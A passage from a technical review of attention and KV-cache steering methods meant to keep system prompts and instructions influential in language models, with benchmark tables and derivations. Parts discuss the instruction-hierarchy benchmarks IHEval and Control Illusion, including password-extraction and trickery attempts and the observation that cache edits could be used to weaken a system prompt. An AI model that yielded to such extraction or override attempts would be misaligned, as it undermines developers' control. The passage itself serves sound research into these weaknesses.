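The strongest directions in SEKA's matrix may be strong regardless of the question. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore decompose the difference between the relevant and irrelevant matrices, $\Omega^+ - \Omega^-$, in *PRISM-Δ*. Suppose one direction has a strength of 10 after either question, while another has a strength of 3 after the relevant question and 1 after the irrelevant one. SEKA would rank the first direction higher. In PRISM-Δ the differences are 0 and 2, so it keeps only the second direction, whose strength depends on the question.

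PRISM-Δ also edits every head instead of a selection, and multiplies the edit by a weight

$$w = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{D - \delta}\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the average distance the head's keys move between the two questions and $\delta$ is a setting. In practice these weights hardly distinguish between heads. With the $\delta$ of 0.08 that the team used for Qwen3 4B on BiasBios, a head whose keys don't move at all gets a weight of 0.65, and an average head gets 0.72. Replacing the weights with 1 lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 91.4%, but unless the team also retuned the gain, that change made the steering about 40% stronger.

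A variant called PRISM-ΔV edits the value vectors as well, an idea that a July 2026 method applies to instructions.

### Results on PASTA's short tasks

Both teams reused three of PASTA's four tasks from 2023. Li, Niu and colleagues dropped JSON formatting because recent models get it right almost every time. They also replaced the pronoun score, since an empty reply scored high on the original because it contains no wrong pronouns. The new score also measures how much of the source text the reply keeps.

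The table averages each method's results over five models without chat training: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion.

| Method | CounterFact | BiasBios | Pronoun changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Asterisks around the span | 53.1 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| PASTA | 82.7 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 81.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
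| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| AdaSEKA | 97.6 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| PRISM-Δ | 98.9 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| PRISM-ΔV | 97.3 | 91.3 | 96.0 |

Of the three tasks, only pronoun changing tests whether a model follows an instruction. Nearly all of the average gain on this task comes from Gemma 3 4B, which scored 41.3% without steering, 81.5% with SEKA and 89.1% with PRISM-Δ. The other four models scored at least 93% without steering. Marking text with asterisks, which had badly hurt LLaMA-7B's performance in 2023, worked slightly better than SEKA on two of the three Qwen3 models.

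The pattern was similar on chat models. PRISM-Δ raised the pronoun score of Gemma 3 4B's chat version from 78.5% to 93.2% but gained less than 1.5 points on two Qwen3 models.

It is also unclear how much the learned directions matter. On CounterFact, stretching the keys in the selected heads along random directions gave Qwen3 4B a score of 95.0%, not far below SEKA's 99.0%. On Gemma 3 12B, random directions scored 63.1%, against 98.9% for SEKA. The learned directions come from questions and their answers, so they may be better at identifying text that answers a question than text that sets a rule.

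SEKA also made the writing worse. Ge and colleagues tested this on BiasBios with Qwen3 4B and, like PASTA's team, measured the variety of short word sequences. That score fell from 4.64 to 3.68 with SEKA and to 4.13 with PRISM-Δ. A judge model's coherence rating fell from 4.28 out of 5 to 3.15 with SEKA and to 3.78 with PRISM-Δ. These figures come from a competing team, but the SEKA paper has no fluency measurements to compare them with.

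Tuning is another obstacle. The best gain for PRISM-Δ ranged in magnitude from 0.05 to 6.0, depending on the task and model. Both teams chose their gains using labelled examples (500 for most tasks), which a developer with a new system prompt would rarely have.

### Long documents and speed

Both teams ran one longer test, the 30-passage version of the Wikipedia task from *Lost in the Middle*, with inputs averaging about 4,400 tokens. Marking the middle passages raised the share of correct answers from 49.1% to 52.7% with SEKA and 54.1% with PRISM-Δ, averaged over the five models and seven positions of the passage with the answer. Marking all 30 passages could slightly lower accuracy when the answer was in the middle, where it was already weak. These results show that key edits can direct attention within a long input, but not that they keep an instruction at the start influential.

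Li, Niu and colleagues measured speed and memory on the same documents with Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory, ten prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 5.87 | Handles one prompt at a time |

On different hardware, Ge and colleagues found that PRISM-Δ took 26% longer than the unmodified model and SEKA about 1% longer. Neither used noticeably more memory.

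### DIRECTER: rejecting steps that go too far

Kang and Kim's tests of SpotLight and PASTA showed that strong steering easily ruins correct answers. Their own method, DIRECTER, checks every steered step. It multiplies the instruction's cached keys by 100, which also multiplies their logits by 100, so 0.5 becomes 50 and −0.5 becomes −50. In the running case, the instruction's share of the head's attention would probably go from 5% to nearly all or nearly none, depending on the signs of the logits.

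Results were much the same for any factor from 10 to 100,000, so Kang and Kim control the strength of steering by changing how many layers they steer.

To decide which layers matter most, DIRECTER runs a short test after it has read the prompt. It scales the instruction's keys in one layer at a time and measures how far this turns the vectors entering and leaving attention in every layer. The average change is the layer's sensitivity. The method then writes each token as follows:

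1. It runs the model without steering and notes the probability of the top token.
2. If the second most likely token has less than half that probability, it keeps the top token and skips steering.
3. Otherwise it steers all the layers and checks the new top token. It accepts this token if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability of its own favourite.
4. If the token fails the check, DIRECTER drops the less sensitive half of the layers and tries again. In a 32-layer model it goes from 32 layers to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then gives up and uses the unsteered prediction.

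Suppose the instruction is to reply in French, and the unsteered model gives "Hello" a probability of 50% and "Bonjour" 30%. Steering can then switch the reply to French. If the model instead gives "Hello" 80% and "Bonjour" 15%, DIRECTER keeps "Hello".

This rule protects the quality of the text, but it would make the method less useful against drift. As an instruction fades, the unsteered model becomes more confident in the wrong word, so DIRECTER can intervene less often. It might still help by keeping early replies consistent with the instruction, so that they don't become bad examples for later ones.

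The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent except for the last row.

| Measure | No steering | Worked examples in the prompt | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval prompts with every rule followed | 73.5 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| Maths: right format | 79.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Maths: right answer | 82.7 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Long lists | 63.4 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| Single documents | 68.6 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Collections of documents | 40.9 | 42.2 | 51.7 |
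| Task completed, ignoring format | 84.8 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Writing quality, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.40 |

DIRECTER improved the format without reducing the number of correct answers, as PASTA and SpotLight had done. The answers may have improved partly because a program extracted each one from the reply, which is easier when the format is right. Adding the acceptance check to PASTA and SpotLight also reduced the harm they did.

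Gains on IFEval were smaller in other models, ranging from 0.3 points on Llama 3.2 1B to 3.2 points on Qwen2.5 3B. Part of the effect may not depend on which tokens are scaled. In Llama 3.1 8B, scaling the instruction raised the combined IFEval score from 77.5% to 81.8%, but scaling randomly chosen tokens in the prompt also raised it, to 79.2%.

DIRECTER produces text about 16% more slowly than the unmodified model and adds almost no memory. It also works with fused kernels.

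The list and document tests use long inputs, but the instruction comes after the long text, whereas a system prompt would come before it. Kang and Kim also removed the longest inputs because these did not fit on their hardware. All the tests score single replies.

### Selective Prompt Anchoring, from code to groups of agents

Selective Prompt Anchoring, Tian and Zhang's 2024 method for code, changes only the final scores of the candidate tokens and leaves attention unchanged. The user picks the text to emphasise, called the anchor. The calculation is the same as in classifier-free guidance, except that the second run replaces the anchor with meaningless filler tokens, which keep every other token at its usual position. Tian and Zhang derive the calculation by treating the scores as a linear function of the anchor's influence and extrapolating.

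Suppose the task is to count uppercase vowels and the anchor is "uppercase". With the anchor, the score for "AEIOU" is 1 higher than the score for "aeiou". Without it, the score is 1 lower, so the anchor adds 2 to the lead of "AEIOU". A strength of 1.5 multiplies that effect by 1.5, which makes the lead −1 + 1.5 × 2 = 2. If these are the only options, the probability of "AEIOU" rises from 73% to 88%.

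The largest gain was on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 88.5% of the problems, up from 75.6%. On two harder sets of coding problems, the average gains were only 1.6 and 1.9 points. Tian and Zhang link coding errors to fading attention partly because failed programs were longer than correct ones for problems of the same difficulty, but a model may also write more code when it has trouble solving a problem.

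Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, applied the method to systems in which several copies of a model work on a problem together. The transcripts grow quickly, and useful sentences get lost in them. Their method, AGENT-RADAR, scores every earlier sentence before an agent writes:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \lambda_s^{\,\text{distance} - 1} \times \lambda_t^{\,\text{age} - 1}$$

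Similarity is how closely the sentence matches the agent's current request. Distance is the number of links between the two agents in the network, and age is the number of rounds since the sentence appeared. Sentences above a threshold and the request itself become the anchor, and the rest of the transcript stays in the input.

The team added AGENT-RADAR to three existing multi-agent systems running Qwen3 4B and tested them on five sets of questions, three of which require facts from several documents. Average scores rose by 8.1 points in GPTSwarm, 5.0 in AutoGen and 2.9 in a debate system.

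These transcripts are closer to dialogue than PASTA's tasks, but the tests score only the answers to the questions. The selection rule would also tend to leave out a standing instruction. If both $\lambda$ values were 0.8, a sentence from the first round would keep only 17% of its similarity score by the tenth, and standing instructions usually start with a low score, as in REA. A developer could avoid this by including the system prompt in the anchor at every turn.

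### SKOP and the fading of activation steering

Activation steering, also called latent steering, does not need the instruction in the prompt. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, typically the average difference between that state with an instruction and without it. If the vector works at any context length, this method would avoid dilution because there is no instruction text to dilute.

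Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that it does not. They studied a version that adds the vector $r$ to a head's queries, with strength $\lambda$. This changes the logit of each token $j$ by

$$\frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The change differs from token to token, so steering moves attention around the whole context. In inputs of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80% of a head's attention. Steering moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more.

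One steered model wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four tests of general ability fell from 59.6% to 26.6%.

Steering the queries works only by shifting attention, so preventing every shift would also prevent the steering. When the team removed the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation among keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

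Their method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), is more selective. It subtracts the keys of less important tokens from those of focus tokens and finds the main directions of these differences. It then removes those directions from the steering vector:

$$r' = r - UU^\top r$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions to remove. The remaining vector can still move attention between focus tokens but moves little of it away from them. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where steering most threatens attention to the focus tokens. It kept over 95% of the steering effect, and average accuracy on the four tests was 55.5%.

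For longer inputs, the team built a vector from an instruction to put the whole reply in double quotation marks. The model had to find facts hidden in a long text and reply in that format. The table shows results, in percent, for ordinary query steering, steering the input to the whole attention layer, and SKOP.

| Measure and method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
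| Format: query steering | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Format: attention-input steering | 89.6 | 83.2 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
| Format: SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| Facts found: no steering | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Facts found: query steering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Facts found: attention-input steering | 98.3 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 68.2 | 55.7 |
| Facts found: SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

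The format score for ordinary query steering fell by more than half as the text grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. SKOP's score fell by about 15%, and the model still found most of the facts. One possible reason for the decline is that a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens whose keys happen to match the steering vector.

This is the only one of these tests that measures how steering toward an instruction changes as the context grows. It covers one model and one simple format, and the long text is a document instead of a conversation. Luo and colleagues also didn't report how well the model keeps the format when the instruction is simply written in the prompt, which is the comparison a developer would need.

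## July 2026: editing the stored values of instructions

The key and query edits of early 2026 move attention from one part of the text to another. V-Steer, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, rescales stored value vectors so that an instruction contributes more whenever a head attends to it, without changing the attention weights. PRISM-ΔV had already edited both values and keys, on short prompts. Zeng and colleagues designed V-Steer for cases where a user's message or a tool's output contradicts the system prompt. Developers want the model to follow the system prompt in these cases, a convention known as the instruction hierarchy.

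### Direct logit attribution

V-Steer chooses heads by direct logit attribution, which traces a predicted word back to the text that made it more likely. A model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the current token's final vector and a vector representing the candidate. Researchers call this output score a logit too.

The final vector is a sum of additions from every layer, and each attention layer's addition is itself a sum over heads and earlier tokens. Leaving out normalisation, the candidate's score therefore splits into separate contributions. The contribution of earlier token $i$ through one head is

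$$c_i = a_i\,(r \cdot W_O v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ the value vector, $W_O$ the matrix that turns the head's output into an addition to the main vector, and $r$ the candidate's vector. Adding up $c_i$ over an instruction's tokens gives the instruction's contribution through that head.

Suppose the system prompt asks for English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to begin with "Je". If the user's request raises the score of "Je" by 0.4 through one attention head and the system prompt lowers it by 0.1, that head favours the user's request.

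Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, added up these contributions over all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The system prompt's rule contributed at least as much as the user's to the first token in 6.5% of conflicts. When both rules were in the user's message, one presented as the majority view and the other as a minority view, the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of cases. Part of this contrast follows from the method, which measures contributions to the token the model was about to write. When the model is about to follow the user's rule, that token is usually one that the rule makes more likely.

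Attribution also misses indirect effects. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which later heads erased about 90% of what one early head wrote. Attribution still indicated that the early head favoured "bottom" over "top", even after the team replaced the head's input with unrelated text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a related problem, that later parts of a model partly compensate when researchers change a head.

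### The edit and the running case

V-Steer works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt once, which fills the KV cache and gives the most likely first token of the reply.
2. For each head, the method computes how much the system instruction and the conflicting text contribute to that token's score.
3. It selects the heads in which the conflicting text contributes more, by at least a small margin.
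4. In those heads, it multiplies the instruction's cached values by 3.5 and the conflicting text's by 0.25.
5. The model writes the whole reply from the edited cache.

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, several heads share one set of keys and values. V-Steer edits the shared values if any head in the group meets the condition in step 3.

Multiplying a value vector by 3.5 has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying its attention weight by 3.5 and leaving the other weights unchanged. The table shows these effective weights for a few heads as percentages, in the order instruction / conflicting text / everything else. The second row is the running example with no conflicting text.

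| Before | V-Steer | The same multipliers on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 20 / 75 | 17.5 / 5 / 75 | 17.9 / 5.1 / 76.9 |
| 5 / 0 / 95 | 17.5 / 0 / 95 | 15.6 / 0 / 84.4 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 175 / 0 / 50 | 77.8 / 0 / 22.2 |

V-Steer's weights don't have to add up to 100, because nothing renormalises them after the edit. So the user's question and other neutral text contribute exactly as much as before, whereas attention steering cuts their contribution by more than half in the last row.

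This protects the rest of the text less than it seems to. In each row, the instruction gains as much relative to the question under both methods, so the head's output points in the same direction and differs only in length. V-Steer's longer output has more influence relative to the other heads. Models also rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the next step uses it, so a much larger contribution from the instruction still leaves a smaller fraction for everything else. V-Steer can therefore cause over-focus too.

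A fixed multiplier does not prevent dilution. If the competing text in the running example grows tenfold, the instruction's effective weight drops from 17.5% to 1.8%.

### Direct conflicts between system and user

The main test comes from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which pairs simple formatting rules that cannot both be followed. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. A program then checks which rule the reply follows. Zeng and colleagues used four settings, combining short and long versions of the rules with two ways of stating the task. The table gives the range of adherence to the system prompt across these settings. The range for the added sentence, which told the model that it must always follow the rule, covers only two of them.

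| Model | No edit | Added sentence | V-Steer on the two rules | V-Steer on whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9–10% | 9–12% | 70–76% | 69–74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7–11% | 11–18% | 79–86% | 49–84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4–18% | 25–32% | 75–92% | 80–89% |

The gains are far larger than any from steering on IFEval, partly because the models started so low. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Llama 3.1 8B favored the user's instructions more than any other model tested, following the system prompt in 10% of conflicts. On different prompts, steering that model's internal state raised its compliance from 13% to 53%. Either method would help less with a model that already follows its system prompt.

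Adding the sentence left the pattern of heads that favoured the user almost unchanged, which may explain why it helped so little.

Zeng had earlier tested a steering vector on conflicting instructions, with one role asking for fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng concluded that the vector strengthened instruction-following regardless of role, but it may just have favoured short replies. V-Steer avoids this problem because the developer marks which text to strengthen and which to weaken.

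But the method strengthens whatever text it is applied to. In another test, the user's message contained both rules, one from an authority such as a CEO and the other from an intern. Zeng and colleagues boosted the intern's rule and suppressed the CEO's. Across three models and three kinds of authority, obedience to the higher-status source fell from 31–61% to 8–23%. Anyone able to edit the cache could weaken a system prompt in the same way.

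### IHEval and models trained for conflicts

The second benchmark, *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is closer to practical use. It has 3,538 examples across nine tasks and gives system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. In one task, the system prompt contains an instruction to extract verbs, but the user asks for a translation into Spanish.

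Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with HieraCRO, a 2026 method that trains models on pairs of system and user instructions. The table shows average scores out of 100 when instructions conflict. The reminder is a paragraph in the system prompt that states the order of priority.

| Model | No edit | Reminder | V-Steer | V-Steer with reminder | HieraCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |
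| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |

V-Steer with the reminder scored higher than the trained model in three of the four cases, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On Llama, its lead depends on a single task, identifying a text's language, where the reminder raised accuracy from 34.1% to 99.2%. That increase accounts for most of the reminder's 9-point gain in the average.

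The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. On Llama, V-Steer scored 70.8 for formatting rules, while the best of three trained models in a separate comparison scored 64.9. On the two safety tasks, V-Steer scored 39.1, against 85.5 for the best trained model. In those tasks, the system prompt contains a password, and the model must grant access only to users who enter it. With V-Steer, the model blocked 58.7% of attempts to gain access by trickery, up from 19.2%, but only 19.4% of attempts to extract the password, up from 11.3%. V-Steer did not help with the tool-output tasks, where scores stayed below 5%.

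High safety scores can also be misleading. In tests with 30 examples per task, Zeng and colleagues raised the multiplier on the instruction from 3.5 to 5. The share of access attempts the model blocked rose from 56.7% to 90.0%, but its accuracy at identifying languages fell from 86.7% to 23.3%. They attribute the apparent improvement in safety to the model producing broken text, which cannot grant access.

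### Against attention steering

Zeng and colleagues also compared V-Steer with attention steering. They applied PASTA's reweighting either to the heads that V-Steer had selected or to all heads, and tuned its strength by the same procedure. With PASTA, adherence on the conflicts from *Control Illusion* was 58–79%, below V-Steer's result in every setting. V-Steer also had the higher average on IHEval.

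One plausible reason is that attention steering can increase an instruction's contribution only so much. If the instruction already has half of a head's attention, reweighting can at most double its contribution, while V-Steer multiplies it by 3.5. The comparison does not include SpotLight's target or InstABoost's tuning, so it does not show how V-Steer ranks against those methods as published.

The speed test used Llama 3.1 8B on a single H200, a data-centre graphics card.

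| Method | Milliseconds per token | Relative time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.3 | 1.00 | 15.40 GB |
| V-Steer | 10.4 | 1.01 | 15.45 GB |
| Attention steering | 24.7 | 2.40 | 15.49 GB |

Attention steering runs without the fused kernel at every step, so the extra time grows with the length of the reply. The slowdown is close to what Li, Niu and colleagues measured for PASTA on long documents.

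The penalty may not be permanent, though. PyTorch's *flexattention for inference* describes a kernel that lets developers modify attention logits without giving up fused code, and reports speeds on par with a leading kernel for text generation. InstABoost's constant bias on a marked span is one such modification. During prefill, V-Steer's attribution needs attention weights that fused kernels discard. Storing all these weights for a long prompt would take a lot of memory, but the calculation uses only the last token's weights, so a careful implementation could compute just those.

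### Selected heads or all heads

Unlike PASTA, which has to search for heads, V-Steer selects them using only the initial pass over the prompt. The next table shows whether the selection matters for Llama 3.1 8B in the same four conflict settings. A reply counts as collapsed if it repeats a five-token sequence more than twice.

| Heads edited | Adherence | Collapsed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by attribution | 79–86% | 0.02% |
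| All | 81–86% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 59–69% | 0.35% |
| Only those that attribution left out | 5–16% | 0.38% |
| Selected by gradients | 79–86% | 0.02% |

Editing all heads, rather than only those selected by attribution, raised adherence by at most 1.4 points in any setting. The heads that attribution left out were nearly useless for enforcing the system prompt. Editing all heads also made repetitive collapse 14 times as frequent, though it still affected only about 3 replies in 1,000. The exact ratio means little because the lower rate, 0.02%, could represent just one or two replies.

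The gradient method estimates a head's total effect on the predicted token, including effects that pass through later layers. Its results were almost identical to those of direct attribution, which suggests that the effects direct attribution misses make little difference here.

### Costs outside a conflict

Exam questions contain no conflicting rules, so Zeng and colleagues measured general ability with the cruder version of V-Steer. This version boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, including the question the model has to answer. At the default strength, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.5 points on MMLU, 2.3 on IFEval and 1.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

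Most of the MMLU loss in the results below comes from strong suppression. The adherence scores are for one of the four conflict settings.

| Multiplier on the user's message | MMLU | Adherence in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.1% | 6.8% |
| 1 (boost only) | 64.2% | 42.5% |
| 0.75 | 64.2% | 60.6% |
| 0.25 (default) | 57.6% | 82.9% |

At a setting of 0.75, the method raises adherence by 54 points and lowers the MMLU score by 1.9. The default setting raises adherence by another 22 points but lowers MMLU by another 6.6. A developer who cannot mark the exact rules would do better to use the milder setting.

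V-Steer also lowered Llama's average score by 2.0 points on the IHEval tasks where the system prompt and the user don't conflict, mostly because of two password tasks. In these tasks, the user entered a password and the model had to decide whether it was right. Scores fell from 66.2% to 57.6% on one and from 64.1% to 56.6% on the other. Scores on the remaining tasks each changed by about 3 points or less, and some rose.

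The collapse rate is the only measure of fluency in these tests, and no judge rated whether replies were relevant. In the formatting conflicts, a ten-sentence reply that ignored the user's question would receive full marks.

### Two turns and beyond

The only multi-turn result in the V-Steer paper comes from an IHEval task with two turns. The first user message contradicts the system prompt's formatting rule, and the model's stored reply follows the user. In half of the test, the second message repeats the contradiction. V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's adherence in the second turn from 20.1% to 64.5%, compared with an increase from 14.5% to 77.1% on single messages.

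Without steering, a bad example in the conversation can make models much less likely to follow the rule in this task. Across six models, Zhang and colleagues found average adherence of 79.6% when the first turn respected the rule and 59.5% when it did not, with a harmless second message in both cases. Adherence fell to 17.7% when the second message also contradicted the rule.

Ordinary drift usually involves no contradiction. A user who asks a vampire character for a recipe has not told it to stop being a vampire, so there is no conflicting text to suppress. In the rule for choosing heads, the conflicting text's contribution is then zero, so V-Steer would select only heads through which the system prompt lowers the score of the predicted token. It would pass over heads where the prompt's influence has only weakened.

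Another difficulty is that the choice depends on a single token. The first token of a reply may show its language but often gives little indication of its tone or length. Each new turn also has a new first token, so a developer would have to repeat the attribution and either restore the original values or multiply the edited ones again. Multiplying by 3.5 twice would scale the values by a factor of about 12. Zeng and colleagues did not test repeated edits.

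The method also requires marked spans. Another language model can mark them well given one worked example, and adherence is then close to that with exact spans. An automatic version, which groups attention heads by where they attend and infers the two spans from the groups, reached only 29–58% adherence in the formatting conflicts.

A developer who suppresses entire earlier turns risks losing what the user said in them. *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, published under a pseudonym, tested this on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each short conversation, an earlier user turn contained a fact, such as an order number, and a rule that the system prompt later replaced with a different one. The test suppressed every turn older than the latest change to the system prompt. The table shows the results with the system prompt's values multiplied by 4.

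| Multiplier on the older turns | Current rule wins | Fact is no longer the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 77% |

Boosting the system prompt alone had no benefit here, unlike in the single-message test. Nearly all the benefit came from mild suppression, and stronger settings mainly made the models lose facts. They often replaced a lost fact with a plausible one. For example, a dog named Bagr became Bagel. When the author left the message containing the fact unsuppressed, Llama 3.1 8B's recall at the strongest setting rose from 11% to 100%.

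In these conversations, the selection rule marked 96% of the shared value sets in Llama 3.1 8B for editing. Individual heads met the condition about half the time, as they would by chance. Four heads share each set, so at least one would meet the condition by chance in 94% of sets. If the rule selected nearly as many sets in the formatting conflicts, that would help explain why editing selected heads and editing all heads gave similar adherence. A stricter threshold preserved every fact, but the model then followed the outdated rule 32 times out of 36.

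The author also points out that Zeng and colleagues never compared V-Steer with deleting the conflicting text, which the method has to locate anyway. Deletion would be simpler, but it shifts every later token and makes the model recompute that part of the cache. The model would also no longer see the request, so it could not explain why it was declining it.

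## October 2026: does lost attention explain the drift?

The success of attention steering does not prove that lost attention causes drift. In October 2026, Xiang tested this more directly by measuring how a prompt's effect on a model's internal state fades as text accumulates, then cancelling the dilution of attention. The fading largely stopped, at least in small models. But other studies from 2025 and 2026 describe drift that dilution explains poorly, so lost attention is probably one cause among several.

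### Two prompts, one text

When two prompts lead to different replies, later differences in the model's internal states may come from the replies rather than the prompts. Xiang therefore followed both prompts with the same human-written text. For example, one prompt mentions rain in Paris, the other snow, and both continue with the same Wikipedia passage. Any difference between the internal states at the same word of the passage must then come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset.

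The main test used 400 pairs of prompts. In a quarter of them the prompts differed by one word, and in the others they were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Eight passages followed each pair. Xiang averaged the offset over the passages, which keeps the part that does not depend on the text that follows, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{offset}(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. If $\alpha = 1$, ten times as much text cuts the offset to a tenth, which is also how fast a prompt's share of attention shrinks when attention is uniform. If $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text cuts the offset to a quarter. The table shows the fitted exponents for Pythia, a family of small research models, and for two Qwen models.

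| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Training makes the prompt's trace fade faster. In Pythia-160m, most of this change happened between steps 128 and 512 of its 143,000-step training run.

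The size of the difference between the prompts hardly affects the rate. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 when the prompts were unrelated sentences and 0.69 when they differed by a single word. The text that follows the prompt does affect the rate. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of that text, the last-layer exponents of trained Pythia-1b fell by about 0.1. This may be because coherent text gives the later layers more relevant material to attend to, which leaves less attention for the prompt.

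These prompts were ordinary sentences, and the models in this part of the study had no chat training. Knowing the weather in Paris does little to help a model predict an unrelated encyclopedia article, so some of the fading may be what good training should produce. A standing instruction stays relevant, so its trace might fade more slowly.

### A bound that applies too late

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the offset. For a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens,

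$$\text{offset}(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on $t$ or $P$. The proof works layer by layer:

1. In the first layer, the tokens after the prompt are identical in both runs, so the prompt can affect them only through direct attention. That effect shrinks as $1/t$.
2. In each later layer, a token can also pick up the average offset of the tokens before it.
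3. The average of $1, \frac12, \frac13, \dots, \frac1t$ is about $(\ln t)/t$, so each extra layer can add one factor of $\ln t$.

The proof requires attention logits to have a fixed upper limit, which follows from the architecture. It also requires that the vectors entering each normalisation step never come close to zero, because rescaling a tiny vector could magnify a small difference. In the sample texts Xiang checked, this second condition held by a wide margin in Pythia but only narrowly in the first block of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The proof does not cover sliding-window layers or Scalable-Softmax, whose logits grow with the context.

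The bound is weak because $C$ can be very large. If a head's highest logit exceeds its lowest by $\Delta$, the prompt's share of attention can be up to $e^\Delta$ times what uniform attention would give it, so the bound is informative only when $t$ is much larger than $Pe^\Delta$. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median $\Delta$ was 17 to 18. With a 30-token prompt, the context would have to be hundreds of millions of tokens long for the bound to be informative, but the model can read only 2,048. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents in the table.

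The theorem also treats the text after the prompt as fixed. It implies that two prompts followed by the same very long text give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. In a real conversation, the prompt also influences the text that follows it.

### Direct attention and relay

Xiang also split the output of each attention layer into the part that comes directly from attention to the prompt and the part relayed through later tokens that already carry some of the prompt's influence.

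In untrained Pythia-160m, relay supplied 73% to 97% of the late offset beyond the first layer and hardly faded, which explains why the model keeps a trace of its prompt for so long. Early training made relay fade much faster, with exponents of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 by step 512.

In the fully trained model, the two parts no longer add up simply. In the later layers, the direct part fades with an exponent of about 0.4 and relay with about 0.2, but their sum fades faster than either, with an exponent of about 0.6. This can happen because they partly cancel. Suppose the direct part contributes 10 and relay contributes −4, for a total of 6. With ten times as much text, they shrink to 4.0 and −2.5, and the total drops to 1.5, about a quarter of what it was.

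Attention weights alone are a poor guide to a prompt's influence. In Pythia-160m, they predicted how fast that influence faded only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, they did not capture influence relayed through intermediate tokens. Afterwards, much of the weight went to the first token and to punctuation marks, which carry little information about the particular prompt. For the same reasons, it is doubtful how well the 2024 attention-decay curves measure influence, or how well a method can preserve it by aiming for a set share of attention on the prompt.

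### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bias to the logits of the prompt's tokens:

$$B = s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the context and $s$ sets the strength. At $s = 1$, the bias multiplies each prompt token's unnormalised weight by $n/P$. Under uniform attention, the $P$ prompt tokens then have a total weight of $n$, against $n - P$ for everything else, so the prompt's share is

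$$\pi' = \frac{n}{2n-P}$$

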